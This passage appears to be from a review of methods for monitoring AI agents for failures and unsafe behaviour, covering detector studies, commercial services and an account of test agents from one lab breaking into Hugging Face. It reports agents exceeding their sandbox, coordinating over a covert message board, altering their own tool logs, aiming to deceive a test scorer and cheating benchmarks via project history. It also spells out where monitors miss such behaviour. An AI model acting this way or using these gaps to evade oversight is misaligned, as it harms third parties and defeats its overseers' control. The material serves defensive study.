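Zhao and colleagues also found that run length can make a detector look better than it is. On one set of programming runs, adding features that describe how steps depend on each other seemed to raise AUROC by 0.147 when the comparison assumed that failure risk changes linearly with run size. The gain disappeared when they allowed that relationship to curve. On τ-bench, a gain of about 0.045 remained under both assumptions.

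The language-model judge called 99% of runs failures, and its probabilities ranked the runs no better than chance. A successful run can end with the same polite transfer as an omission, so the transcript may not show which occurred. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that judges relied on confident closing language instead of checking what had changed. A simple detector based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.83 on a newer version of τ-bench.

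The performance of text detectors can depend heavily on the test set-up, though. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, replacing the GPT-4o model that played the customer with a local model cut the text detector's AUROC from 0.805 to 0.547. The activation detector's AUROC rose slightly, from 0.781 to 0.810.

Simple baselines matter even more for claims about finding the step where a run went wrong. On three of the τ-bench datasets, a rule that always picks the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. An omission has no decisive step, so its label marks the point where the agent gave up, usually at the end of the run. Among failures with a decisive step confirmed by replay, the best such rule was right 44% of the time, compared with 42% for random guessing.

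### Whether successful runs count as labels

Naagarajan and Streif call their detector label-free because it uses no failure labels for fitting or for setting the threshold, but it does need labels for successful runs. In τ-bench, these labels come from checking the final database state, which also identifies the failures. An operator who could check every run this way would not need the detector. The detector is useful when the check comes late or covers only a sample, for example if customers confirm a week later that their refunds arrived.

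Naagarajan and Streif also used failure labels to evaluate their design. They support their choice to read activations from the model's last layer by comparing detection scores across layers, and calculating those scores requires known failures.

The success labels may not need to be perfect. In a smaller test with 21 successful runs, adding failures until they made up 30% of the reference hardly changed the activation detector's AUROC, because most steps in a failed run are ordinary and barely move the averages. The text detector represents each run as a whole, so the failed runs added the language of giving up to its reference, and its AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.753. The activation detector's result suggests that an operator whose agent rarely fails could fit one to all past runs without sorting them, though one small test is weak evidence.

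Collecting enough successful runs can be harder. Five were nearly as good a reference as 21, but a Qwen agent succeeded in only 3 of its 50 airline runs. Naagarajan and Streif estimate that the agent would need about a thousand runs to match the 64 successes in their main test. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), which also trains a detector on successful runs, acknowledges that success can be rare or hard to define.

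Even with a good reference, most alarms would be false if failures were rare. The best combination of activations, text and tool errors caught 63% of failures at a 10% false-alarm rate. If 5% of runs failed, a quarter of its alarms would be correct, and if 1% failed, only 6% would be correct. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the scores to decide which runs people review first.

Wrong actions were easier than omissions to detect from activations. In the smaller test, the AUROC was 0.90 for runs where the agent tried to make a wrong change and 0.76 for runs where it gave up. Both figures are somewhat too high because the same successful runs served as both the reference and the comparison group. In one case, a retail agent tried to exchange an order using the invented number #W0000000. The request read like a normal one, but the activations were far from the reference. These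 were a small model's mistakes, so a capable agent that deliberately exceeds its authority using valid order numbers may not produce the same signal.

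## Tests on unsafe behaviour that looks like ordinary activity

No published study appears to have directly tested whether cloud detectors can find unsafe agents. A direct test would fit a detector such as LLM-MAD to the logs and machine metrics of ordinary agent runs, then score it on runs that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The available evidence is indirect. It comes from studies that recorded system calls instead of metrics, attacked a computer with scripts instead of agents, or used a language model instead of a cloud detector.

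Suitable data are scarce. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, released 10,796 OpenTelemetry traces of a research assistant built by NVIDIA. The published counts imply that only about 400 of these runs are benign, which is few for training a detector only on normal runs. The traces would also need matching processor and network readings before LLM-MAD could use them.

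LLM-MAD is also designed to label each time step normal or anomalous, whereas an operator needs a verdict on each run. At the imaginary company with 10,000 runs a day, a new run starts every 8.6 seconds on average, so runs would often overlap, and an alarm for one second would not show which run caused it. Giving each run its own container would separate them, but LLM-MAD uses the first ten seconds of each window only as context, and the kettle run probably ends within those ten seconds.

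### System calls from attacked agents

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* comes closest to the missing test. Its dataset, ACE, covers 4,047 sessions of Claude Code running on Claude Haiku 4.5, each in its own container. For each session, it pairs the transcript and the descriptions of the available tools with about 3,500 system-call events recorded on the machine. It does not include processor or memory readings. Some sessions contain an attack, such as a tampered tool package, an instruction hidden in a file or web page, or a harmful request that the user presents as part of a harmless task.

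The harmless sessions, like the malicious ones, start programs, search the file system and contact outside servers. The median harmless session matches the median malicious one on the system-call measures that help detectors most. Detectors therefore have to rely on the minority of sessions with extreme values.

The ACE study tested Falco, an open-source Linux monitor that is already common on cloud servers and raises an alert when system calls match one of its rules. Scoring each session by how many different Falco rules it triggered gave an AUROC of only 0.565, a little better than guessing. This is evidence against applying server rules to agents unchanged, but weaker evidence about detectors that learn, because nobody fitted Falco to ordinary agent sessions. The study also tested an LSTM that models the order of system calls, much as DeepLog models the order of log keys, and reports that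 it did worse than the study's main detectors.

The table gives the average AUROC of the ten main detectors for four kinds of attack. The results show which record contains the evidence. They do not test training on normal activity alone, because all ten detectors received labelled examples of attacks, in training or in their prompts.

| Attack | Transcript and tool descriptions | System calls | Both |
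|---|---|---|---|
| A tool secretly copies credentials into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Data go to a different server | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.871 |
| Retrieved text contains manipulated references | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Hidden text changes the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

The credential theft never appears in the transcript, so the agent's own record is of little use for detecting it. Manipulated references change the text but don't cause distinctive system calls. Using both records was the best or nearly the best option for all 12 kinds of attack in the study. When XGBoost was tested on a whole family of attacks left out of its training data, its AUROC was 0.850 with both records and 0.750 with system calls alone.

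These scores probably overstate how well the detectors that use system calls perform. The study labelled a session malicious only if the attack left a sign specified in advance, and for 70 of the 141 attack designs that sign consisted entirely of system calls. It labelled most attacked sessions without the sign harmless. It also excluded three kinds of attack that leave no sign in either record, including attacks in which tools return false content.

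Changing the agent also caused problems here. The researchers tested the detectors on 592 sessions of a different agent, and XGBoost still reached 0.842. TabPFN, another detector, fell to 0.662, mainly because of one measure, the number of paths used in the temporary folder. Claude Code writes to that folder in every session, but the second agent did not use it in 57% of sessions.

### Malicious work inside encrypted traffic

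A company may be able to see only an agent's encrypted network traffic. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded this traffic and session logs for 3,114 agent runs. They trained 13 existing traffic classifiers on labelled runs, using only features such as the size, direction and timing of packets.

Only 20 of the 209 test runs were malicious, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right 90.4% of the time. All 13 classifiers were right more than 90% of the time, but seven of them caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. AWF, the weakest classifier, was right 90.4% of the time and caught three of the 20.

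Four classifiers caught nearly all the runs in which an agent attacked a website, but none of those in which it wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox. Li and colleagues explain that scanning a website produces distinctive traffic, while malicious code differs from ordinary code mostly in its content, which encryption hides. Some behaviour remains visible, such as repeated attempts to get past a security control and extra calls to the model. An agent that succeeded at the first attempt would presumably leave fewer of these signs.

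Some classifiers did much better. Tik-Tok, a method for recognising websites from packet timing, was right 98.1% of the time and did relatively well on all three kinds of misuse. But the training and test runs came from the same 20 tasks, so Tik-Tok may have learned the traffic of those tasks rather than a general sign of harm, and the traffic of a new malicious task could look quite different.

### Suspicious logins that a statistical detector missed

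*From Noise to Signal* (Henshaw and Karmakar, 2026) tested the anomaly detector in OpenSearch, a widely used monitoring platform, on logins rather than agents. The detector uses random cut forests, which are related to the isolation forest. It tracks numbers such as failed logins per interval and flags departures from their previous pattern. The paper compared it with Wazuh, a security monitor that uses fixed rules, and with three language models.

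One test used a virtual network on a laptop, where a machine with attack software tried to log in to an Ubuntu desktop. Hundreds of login events were condensed into 75 scenarios, 24 normal and 51 anomalous. Twenty of the anomalous scenarios were borderline cases, such as several failed logins followed by a successful one from the same address.

| Method | Anomalous scenarios caught, out of 51 | False alarms, out of 24 | Borderline cases caught, out of 20 |
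|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 2 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16 | 0 | 5 |
| Wazuh | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| OpenSearch | 13 | 0 | 3 |

OpenSearch raised no false alarms but missed 38 of the 51 anomalous scenarios. A few failed logins may not change an hourly count enough to trigger an alert, even if the successful login that follows is the important event. Wazuh's most frequent attack alert was for nonexistent usernames, so an attacker who knew a valid username would not trigger it. GPT-OSS did badly mainly because only 22 of its 75 answers had the required format. Of those 22, 21 were correct.

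The language models had an easier task than OpenSearch. OpenSearch had to find each problem in a stream of numbers, while the models received a written description of the scenario and a list of seven suspicious patterns. Whoever wrote "multiple failed login attempts followed by successful login" had already picked out the relevant events. Llama's recall of 88% therefore does not show how well it would do on raw logs.

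None of the attackers was an AI agent. An agent usually works with credentials its operator supplied, so it can misuse them without a failed login. This also limits how far another cloud result applies. *Confidence-Guided Cross-Modal Knowledge Transfer for Multimodal Anomaly Detection in Microservice Systems* describes a fault in which login errors filled the log while processor load, memory use and latency stayed normal. Its detector handled the fault by giving the log more weight, which works only when the log contains errors.

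### An auditor that reads the task

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tests a language-model auditor on 303 agent runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks. The agents use a command line, files, a browser and a chat system. Some of the harm comes from malicious requests or from simulated colleagues who press the agent to do something unsafe, and the rest comes from the agent's carelessness on harmless tasks.

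The auditor reads the task's instructions, the agent's reasoning, its recent actions and their results, and the data it exchanged with outside services. It receives no system telemetry. The instructions matter most for ordinary-looking actions, because deleting a folder may be right for one task and harmful for another.

Auditing every action is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues added rules to select which proposed actions to audit. A rule can match a single action or a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, assesses each selected action before it runs. The same model revised the rules and the audit instructions over five rounds, using runs labelled safe or unsafe, so this method needs failure labels.

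| Method | Recall | False-alarm rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Original rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Revised rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The revised rules cut token use by 69% and halved the false-alarm rate, but they also reduced recall somewhat. Auditing every action caught ten unsafe runs that were missed when the rules selected which actions to audit. In five of these runs, the rules had skipped the decisive action. Two of the skipped actions were browser clicks, which the trace recorded only as the number of an element on the page, so no rule could distinguish a "Cancel" button from a "Delete" button.

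The recall figures also include some detections in which the auditor reached no verdict. Anthropic's safety filters sometimes refused to process an audit request, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection. With the revised rules, 14 of the 59 detections depended entirely on a refusal. Without those 14, recall could be as low as 55.6%. In one case, the filter reacted to the task's wording rather than to the agent's actions. The task asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", and the filter stopped refusing when that word was removed.

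Precision is high in this test because 81 of the 149 runs were unsafe. With the revised rules, the auditor flagged 59 of the unsafe runs and four of the 68 safe ones, a precision of 94%. At the imaginary company, the same rates would produce about seven correct alarms and 590 false ones a day, a precision of 1.2%.

Even the false-alarm rate of 5.9% is uncertain, because the same rules and instructions gave a rate of 24.2% on a separate set of 33 safe runs that Zhang and colleagues used for validation. They also kept only runs on which an automatic check and a language-model judge agreed, and excluded runs in which the agent attempted something unsafe without completing it. This filtering makes the labels more reliable but probably removes many difficult cases.

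Abbasi and colleagues reviewed 11 evaluations of agent detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test data. None of the evaluations varied that share. They also tested one of their own detectors with attacks at 2% of runs. Its precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless runs resembled attacks.

Their results also suggest that a detector transfers better if it compares actions with the user's request. They trained several detectors on one benchmark, AgentDrift, and tested them on another, AgentDojo. None ranked the AgentDojo runs better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52. One of the same designs reached 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo, where fixed attack phrases can reveal the correct label. AlignmentCheck, a monitor trained on neither benchmark, reached 0.930. It uses a language model to judge whether the agent's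 latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set.

AlignmentCheck would still produce mostly false alarms in practice. If 2% of runs were attacks, only 9.6% of the runs it flagged would be attacks. The failed transfers also give reason to doubt that detectors built for cloud services would work on agents. The detectors that failed did so even though they had learned from agents' tool calls, and a cloud detector would start with patterns from a different kind of system.

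### Comparing groups of agents

A language model can read the whole log and still accept an unsafe action as normal work. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench, some agents ran `git log`, a command programmers use every day to list a project's past changes, and found the official solution there. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when shown such an action, called the command a routine step. It recognised the problem only after receiving a report that described the exploit.

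Their tool, also called Hodoscope, looks for behaviour that is more common in one group of runs than in others. The groups might be different models working on the same tasks. A language model first summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason, leaving out details such as file names. Hodoscope then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together. For each group $g$, it computes

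$$\Delta_g(p) = f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f_{g'}(p)$$

where $f_g(p)$ is how densely the group's actions cluster around point $p$ and $K$ is the number of groups. A high value marks behaviour typical of that group. A person then reads a few of the actions at that point and decides whether they are a problem. Hodoscope needs no examples of misbehaviour, but it also gives no verdict, so it has no recall or false-alarm rate to compare with those of other detectors.

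Zhong and colleagues used it to find a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that the organisers have removed from a software project. The map for one model, MiniMax-M2.5, had a distinctive cluster of actions that searched the project's history. The history still contained the removed code, and the agent had been copying it. The organisers deleted the history and tested the models again.

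| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

The fall in MiniMax-M2.5's score is convincing, especially as its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds once it had to write the code itself. The falls for the other four models are less certain. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks and that each of these four scores fell by the equivalent of only two tasks. Some of that could be chance variation between attempts.

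Hodoscope can save reviewers a great deal of reading by suggesting an order in which to read the actions. On Commit0, the first action on its list was an example of the exploit, whereas a reviewer reading in random order would have reached one after about six. The advantage was larger on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, where the first clear case came at about the fourth action instead of the ninety-first.

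Hodoscope misses misbehaviour that is equally common in all groups because its formula subtracts the average of the other groups from $f_g$. If every model had searched the project's history equally often, $\Delta_g$ would be zero, however serious the cheating. The flaw in Commit0 stood out because MiniMax-M2.5 exploited it more than the others did. A company that runs all its agents on one model with the same instructions may have no useful group for comparison. It could compare the weeks before and after an update, but a leak present in both periods would cancel out.

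Zhong and colleagues also acknowledge that misbehaviour in only a few runs may not form a visible cluster. Hodoscope is therefore better suited to finding repeated misbehaviour than a single mistake. One support reply sent to the wrong customer would probably go unnoticed among thousands of correct ones, particularly since their summaries would be nearly the same once names were removed.

### A reply to the wrong customer

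Suppose the support agent sends its kettle reply to the wrong customer, in a run that lies 0.5 standard deviations above average on both calls per minute and outbound data. With a correlation of 0.9, as in the earlier example, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$D^2 = \frac{0.25 - 0.45 + 0.25}{0.19} \approx 0.26$$

The threshold that 99% of ordinary runs stay below was 9.2. If the measurements follow a joint normal distribution, about 88% of ordinary runs lie further from the average than the run with the mistake, so a threshold low enough to catch the mistake would flag them too.

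A more powerful detector using the same measurements would not help, because the run contains no unusual step. ACE's system-call features have the same limitation, since they count events such as network connections but don't record who a message was for.

A detector first needs the recipient's address, which OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out. Most customers write to a shop only occasionally, so a detector that flagged unfamiliar addresses would flag a large share of correct replies. It therefore has to compare the address with something else from the same run, and the right comparison depends on what went wrong.

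| What happened | What the recipient's address should be compared with |
|---|---|
| The agent found the right customer record but sent the reply elsewhere | The address in the customer record |
| The agent opened the record of another customer with the same surname | The address that sent the original request |
| The customer asked for the reply to go to her husband | The text of the request, which shows that the reply is correct |

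In the second case, the recipient matches the record the agent opened, so a check against that record would pass. In the third, both address checks would wrongly flag a reply the customer wanted. A simple rule can compare addresses without training, but a person or a language model has to read the request to recognise the exception.

The check has to happen before `send_reply` runs. The sender's address should come from the mail server rather than from the agent's summary of the request, since an agent that has confused two customers may report the wrong sender too.

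## Agent monitoring in production: Google, Snowflake and the Hugging Face attack

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection service analyses the records of an agent's session instead of checking each call before it runs, and is meant to catch many kinds of problem. It was in private preview in September 2026, so customers had to apply to use it. It covers agents that customers build with Google's development kit and run on its cloud platform.

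### Google's statistical first pass

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers of detection. The first uses statistical methods and small machine-learning models to scan all traffic for unusual sessions. The second uses a language model to classify each flagged session as a threat or not. The third examines individual tool calls and the history of their arguments. The service uses OpenTelemetry logs and traces, and customers must switch on the recording of prompts and responses, which is off by default in OpenTelemetry.

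Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes an inventory agent with a tool called `list_inventory`. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails, and the agent may not break any explicit policy. The first layer flags the session because of the number of calls and the repetition. The language model then classifies the exchange as systematic scraping and reports a "Resource exhaustion" finding with Critical severity and a probability of 95%. It recommends limiting or blocking the user's access to the tool, adding authorisation checks for bulk access, and setting an alert for similar patterns.

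A competitor copying the catalogue and an employee doing a stock check could produce the same calls, so whether this finding is correct depends on who the user is. The 95% is the service's own estimate for one session, and Google has published no recall, false-alarm rate or other accuracy figure to compare it with.

If the first layer doesn't flag a session, it gets neither the language model's review nor the closer check of its tool calls, the two layers best able to work out what a call was for. The misdirected kettle reply would probably go unflagged, since the number and order of its calls are normal. A user who retrieved 100 items a day for two months might also go unflagged if the first layer scores each session separately.

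The first layer therefore limits the recall of the whole service. If it flagged 60% of unsafe sessions and the language model recognised 90% of those, the service would catch 54%. Even a perfect language model would raise that only to 60%. An operator could estimate how many unsafe sessions the first layer misses by also sending a random sample of unflagged sessions to the language model. But if one unflagged session in a thousand is unsafe, a sample of 1,000 would contain about one, so a reliable estimate would need a much larger sample.

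Monitoring in layers reduces computing costs. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more compute-intensive one on the small share that looked risky. Google's first layer saves money in a similar way, but it looks for statistical outliers, so it is worse at catching harm that looks ordinary.

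The service also runs separately from the agent to avoid slowing it down. An application can fetch the findings and block later tool calls if the severity and probability are high enough. That might stop the scraping partway through the catalogue, but it could not recall an email that had already been sent. Google is working on letting customers write detectors that combine plain language with fixed rules, and test them on past traffic. A shop could use this to flag replies whose recipient differs from the sender of the request. The rule would have to run on every session to catch the kettle reply, not just on sessions the first layer had flagged.

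### Baselines that move with the agent

A statistical first pass must define an agent's normal behaviour, which changes with its users, instructions and tools. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent before relying on alarms. The data include how often the agent chooses each tool, how many reasoning steps it takes and how often it passes a case to a human.

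After that, the guidance recommends a rolling baseline, which the system keeps recalculating from recent data. Weekly windows suit agents under active development, and windows of a month or more suit stable ones. AWS warns that if the baseline is frozen at launch, every day will eventually look anomalous. A rolling baseline reduces the need for the deliberate retraining that LumiMAS required after a new tool was added, but it also adapts to unapproved changes.

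Suppose the support agent opens an average of 100 customer records a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and an alarm goes off when the daily count reaches three standard deviations above the baseline. Then a fault makes the agent open two more records each day than the day before. The table shows the effect once the drift has lasted longer than the baseline's window. The figures are illustrative and ignore weekly patterns.

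| Baseline | Gap between today's count and the baseline average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last 7 days | 8 records, less than one standard deviation | Usually no alarm |
| Last 28 days | 29 records, about 1.5 standard deviations | Usually no alarm |
| Frozen at launch | Grows by two records a day | Alarm on a typical day after about two weeks |

The drift spreads out the counts within the 28-day window and raises their standard deviation to about 19, so the gap of 29 records is only about 1.5 standard deviations. Measured against the original standard deviation, it would be 2.9, almost enough to trigger the alarm. After 50 days the agent opens twice as many records as it used to, and neither rolling baseline triggers the alarm.

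The longer window isn't a complete solution, and the frozen baseline would raise the same alarm if the shop had simply gained customers. AWS recommends comparing anomalies with changes to the agent's configuration and model, which would help explain a sudden jump. For slow drift, an operator could keep an old baseline alongside the rolling one and have somebody explain any large difference between them before discarding the old one.

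### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

Snowflake, which sells software for storing and analysing business data, has published the results of a human review of 610 sessions that its detector flagged in internal Snowflake data. The detector uses language models to judge an agent's trajectory (the ordered sequence of goals, decisions and actions in a session) rather than learning a statistical baseline. The counts are Snowflake's own, and the shares are calculated from them.

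| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Reviewers therefore looked at about 29 sessions for each confirmed case. Even if all 28 unresolved sessions turned out to be dangerous, the dangerous share would rise only to 8%. Snowflake says the figures do not represent accuracy in production, because the detector chose the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. The figures also can't be used to estimate recall, because nobody in this review looked at sessions that the detector had not flagged.

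Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work that involves the same steps as an attack, such as defensive security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. For example, an engineer checking permissions may have an agent list which accounts can open which databases, and an intruder would want the same list. The two cases differ in who asked for the work and whether that person had the authority to ask for it. Snowflake found that neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for that context. This finding is a reason for caution about Google's 95% figure, and it suggests that raising a confidence threshold would not remove most of these false alarms.

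In another account of the detector, Snowflake says that a small model first screens each trajectory, and a more capable model then assesses the flagged ones using context such as the user's role and authorised tasks. In a three-week trial on about 6,000 sessions from security testers, the detector initially found risky activity by every tester, but raised no alerts after taking their authorised work into account. This greatly reduced false alarms, but the trial does not show whether the detector would have noticed a tester, or a tester's agent, going beyond the authorised work.

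A second trial covered about 12,000 trajectories from engineering staff. The detector flagged three users. One case was genuine, as an agent had ended a process for everyone sharing a cloud workspace. The other two were false alarms caused by software development that resembled a network scan. Three other models also reviewed every trajectory, and people checked the cases on which the models disagreed. This is a sensible way to look for cases the detector missed, but Snowflake did not publish how many it found, and no person would have reviewed an action that looked harmless to all three models.

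Snowflake also reports 98.2% accuracy for the fast models it plans to use, but not the share of test sessions that were dangerous. If that share was below 1.8%, a detector that never raised an alarm would have been more accurate.

### Alarms before and after the Hugging Face attack

Authorised security work can also hide a real attack. In July 2026, OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were meant to have no internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from these tests broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report says it received alerts before and after the break-in.

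| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the internal research network | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service under heavy agent traffic | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, and took the service offline |
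| 11–13 July | OpenAI's report lists no alert of its own | The attack continued |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual identity-related requests inside OpenAI | Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Evidence from the two companies matched | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |

The detector worked on 27 June, and the responders correctly identified the source of the activity. Probing a network must have seemed less alarming in a test of hacking ability than elsewhere. The responders also learned that the agents were using an internal service as an improvised message board, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not recognise its significance at the time. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its security tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)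 concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The alert of 19 July came from later activity against OpenAI's own systems and was not about Hugging Face either. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, that alert would not have occurred, and OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face's investigation.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an anomaly-detection system in which a language model sorts through security telemetry, and says that correlating several signals revealed the break-in. This is evidence from a real attack that monitoring cloud systems can find unsafe agents. But Hugging Face had a simpler distinction to make than OpenAI, because no outsider had permission to control its production machines. It has not published a false-alarm rate or the time of the first signal.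 The attack happened mostly over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the response may have been slower than the detection.

### Which records identified the agents

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three matches on 20 July connected the two investigations:

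- OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that its agents had used, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack.
- The network name of one of OpenAI's internal services appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- The same outside storage account appeared there too.

Tracing the attack to OpenAI's agents required records from both companies. Hugging Face had evidence of an attack but could not tell whose agents were responsible, while OpenAI knew that its agents were misbehaving but not that they had attacked Hugging Face. A detector that scored each agent's run separately could not have connected the misbehaviour to the attack.

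Hugging Face reconstructed a timeline of the attack from about 17,600 actions, dated 9 to 13 July and recovered from the agents' logs on an outside code sandbox (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). From these actions, it inferred that the agents' goal was to steal the solutions to their test.

Investigators who could also read the agents' reasoning reached a somewhat different conclusion. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts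 of the agents' actions and reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in or the message board, so agents that communicated in other ways could be missing. To check, Wijk and colleagues traced 100 random messages back to their senders and estimated that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the board's activity. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had altered some records of their own tool calls, mostly in small tests.

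OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation had worked. The account of the alerts therefore rests on OpenAI's report.

### Whether learned baselines would have helped

No one appears to have run the detectors from earlier sections on these records, but the facts of the case suggest two likely weaknesses. A detector trained on ordinary ExploitGym runs would have learned to treat probing machines and exploiting flaws as normal, because the test requires some of this. A rolling baseline built from June's runs could also have treated the agents' use of the message board as normal, because they had been leaving one another messages since 12 May.

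Hodoscope's method of comparing groups would have shown little difference among the 533 agents already active on the board before the attack, because more than 90% of them joined in. Comparing them with agents that never found the board might have worked.

A cloud detector would probably have had its best chance of spotting the problem at the internal service that carried the messages. Heavy traffic from agents brought that service down on 4 July, and AIOps tools are built to find this kind of fault. A detector watching the service could have raised an alarm as the traffic grew, but someone would still have had to recognise that the cause was agents communicating without permission.

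OpenAI claims its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have detected the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents often discussed their intentions openly and recognised that the attack was outside their task. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, and it has not published how many false alarms the system would have raised on other runs. An earlier alert would have helped only if the responders had stopped the run, which they did not do on 27 June.

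OpenAI has since changed that default. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Responders are then expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under this rule, an alert like the one on 27 June should lead to a pause unless somebody can show that the activity is harmless, which is a stronger requirement than showing that it came from an authorised test. OpenAI is also adding sensors on its machines and building tools to stop evaluations quickly.

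### The work of reviewing alarms

The rule makes false alarms more disruptive, because each one can interrupt legitimate work. Flagged cases also take time to review. Snowflake's detector processes about 18,000 trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36. At half an hour each, reviewing these would take up to 18 hours a day. If only 3.4% were genuine, as in the review of 610 sessions, reviewers would find about one dangerous case a day. The true share may be different, because the 3.4% comes from a different set of sessions than the daily figures. Snowflake does not report how long a review takes, and half an hour may be too short, since its reviewers checked the original request, the agent's actions, evidence of authorisation and the outcome.

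Srikumar and Nguyen point to the same problem in computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71% of security operations centre staff report burnout. Reviewing agents can also require specialist knowledge. If a bank's agent rejects a new client, the reviewer has to know enough about banking rules to tell a defensible decision from a discriminatory one.

Language models can do some of the log review. Hugging Face used them to analyse its log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands, so it ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. An organisation that relies on a commercial model for this work should check before an incident whether the model will process malicious code.

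Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on language models, and spent about $400,000 of computing credits in six days. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although the credits also covered analysis of the message board and other experiments. The models made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators could not check everything by hand because many transcripts were millions of tokens long.

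To reduce the load, AWS suggests sending performance alarms to automated investigation and alarms about unusual behaviour to human reviewers, and escalating security alarms at once. But a problem's first symptom may put it in the wrong category. The failure of OpenAI's internal service on 4 July looked like a performance problem, and only an investigation revealed that agents had taken control of the service. An automated investigation should therefore be able to pass a case to the security team when it finds a new administrator account or another unauthorised change.

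Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring agents more closely the more harm they could do. An agent that summarises meeting notes would get a light check, while one that handles loan applications would get detailed logs and closer review. For the support agent, a company could review every reply that contains personal data and goes to an address other than the sender's, and only a sample of the rest.
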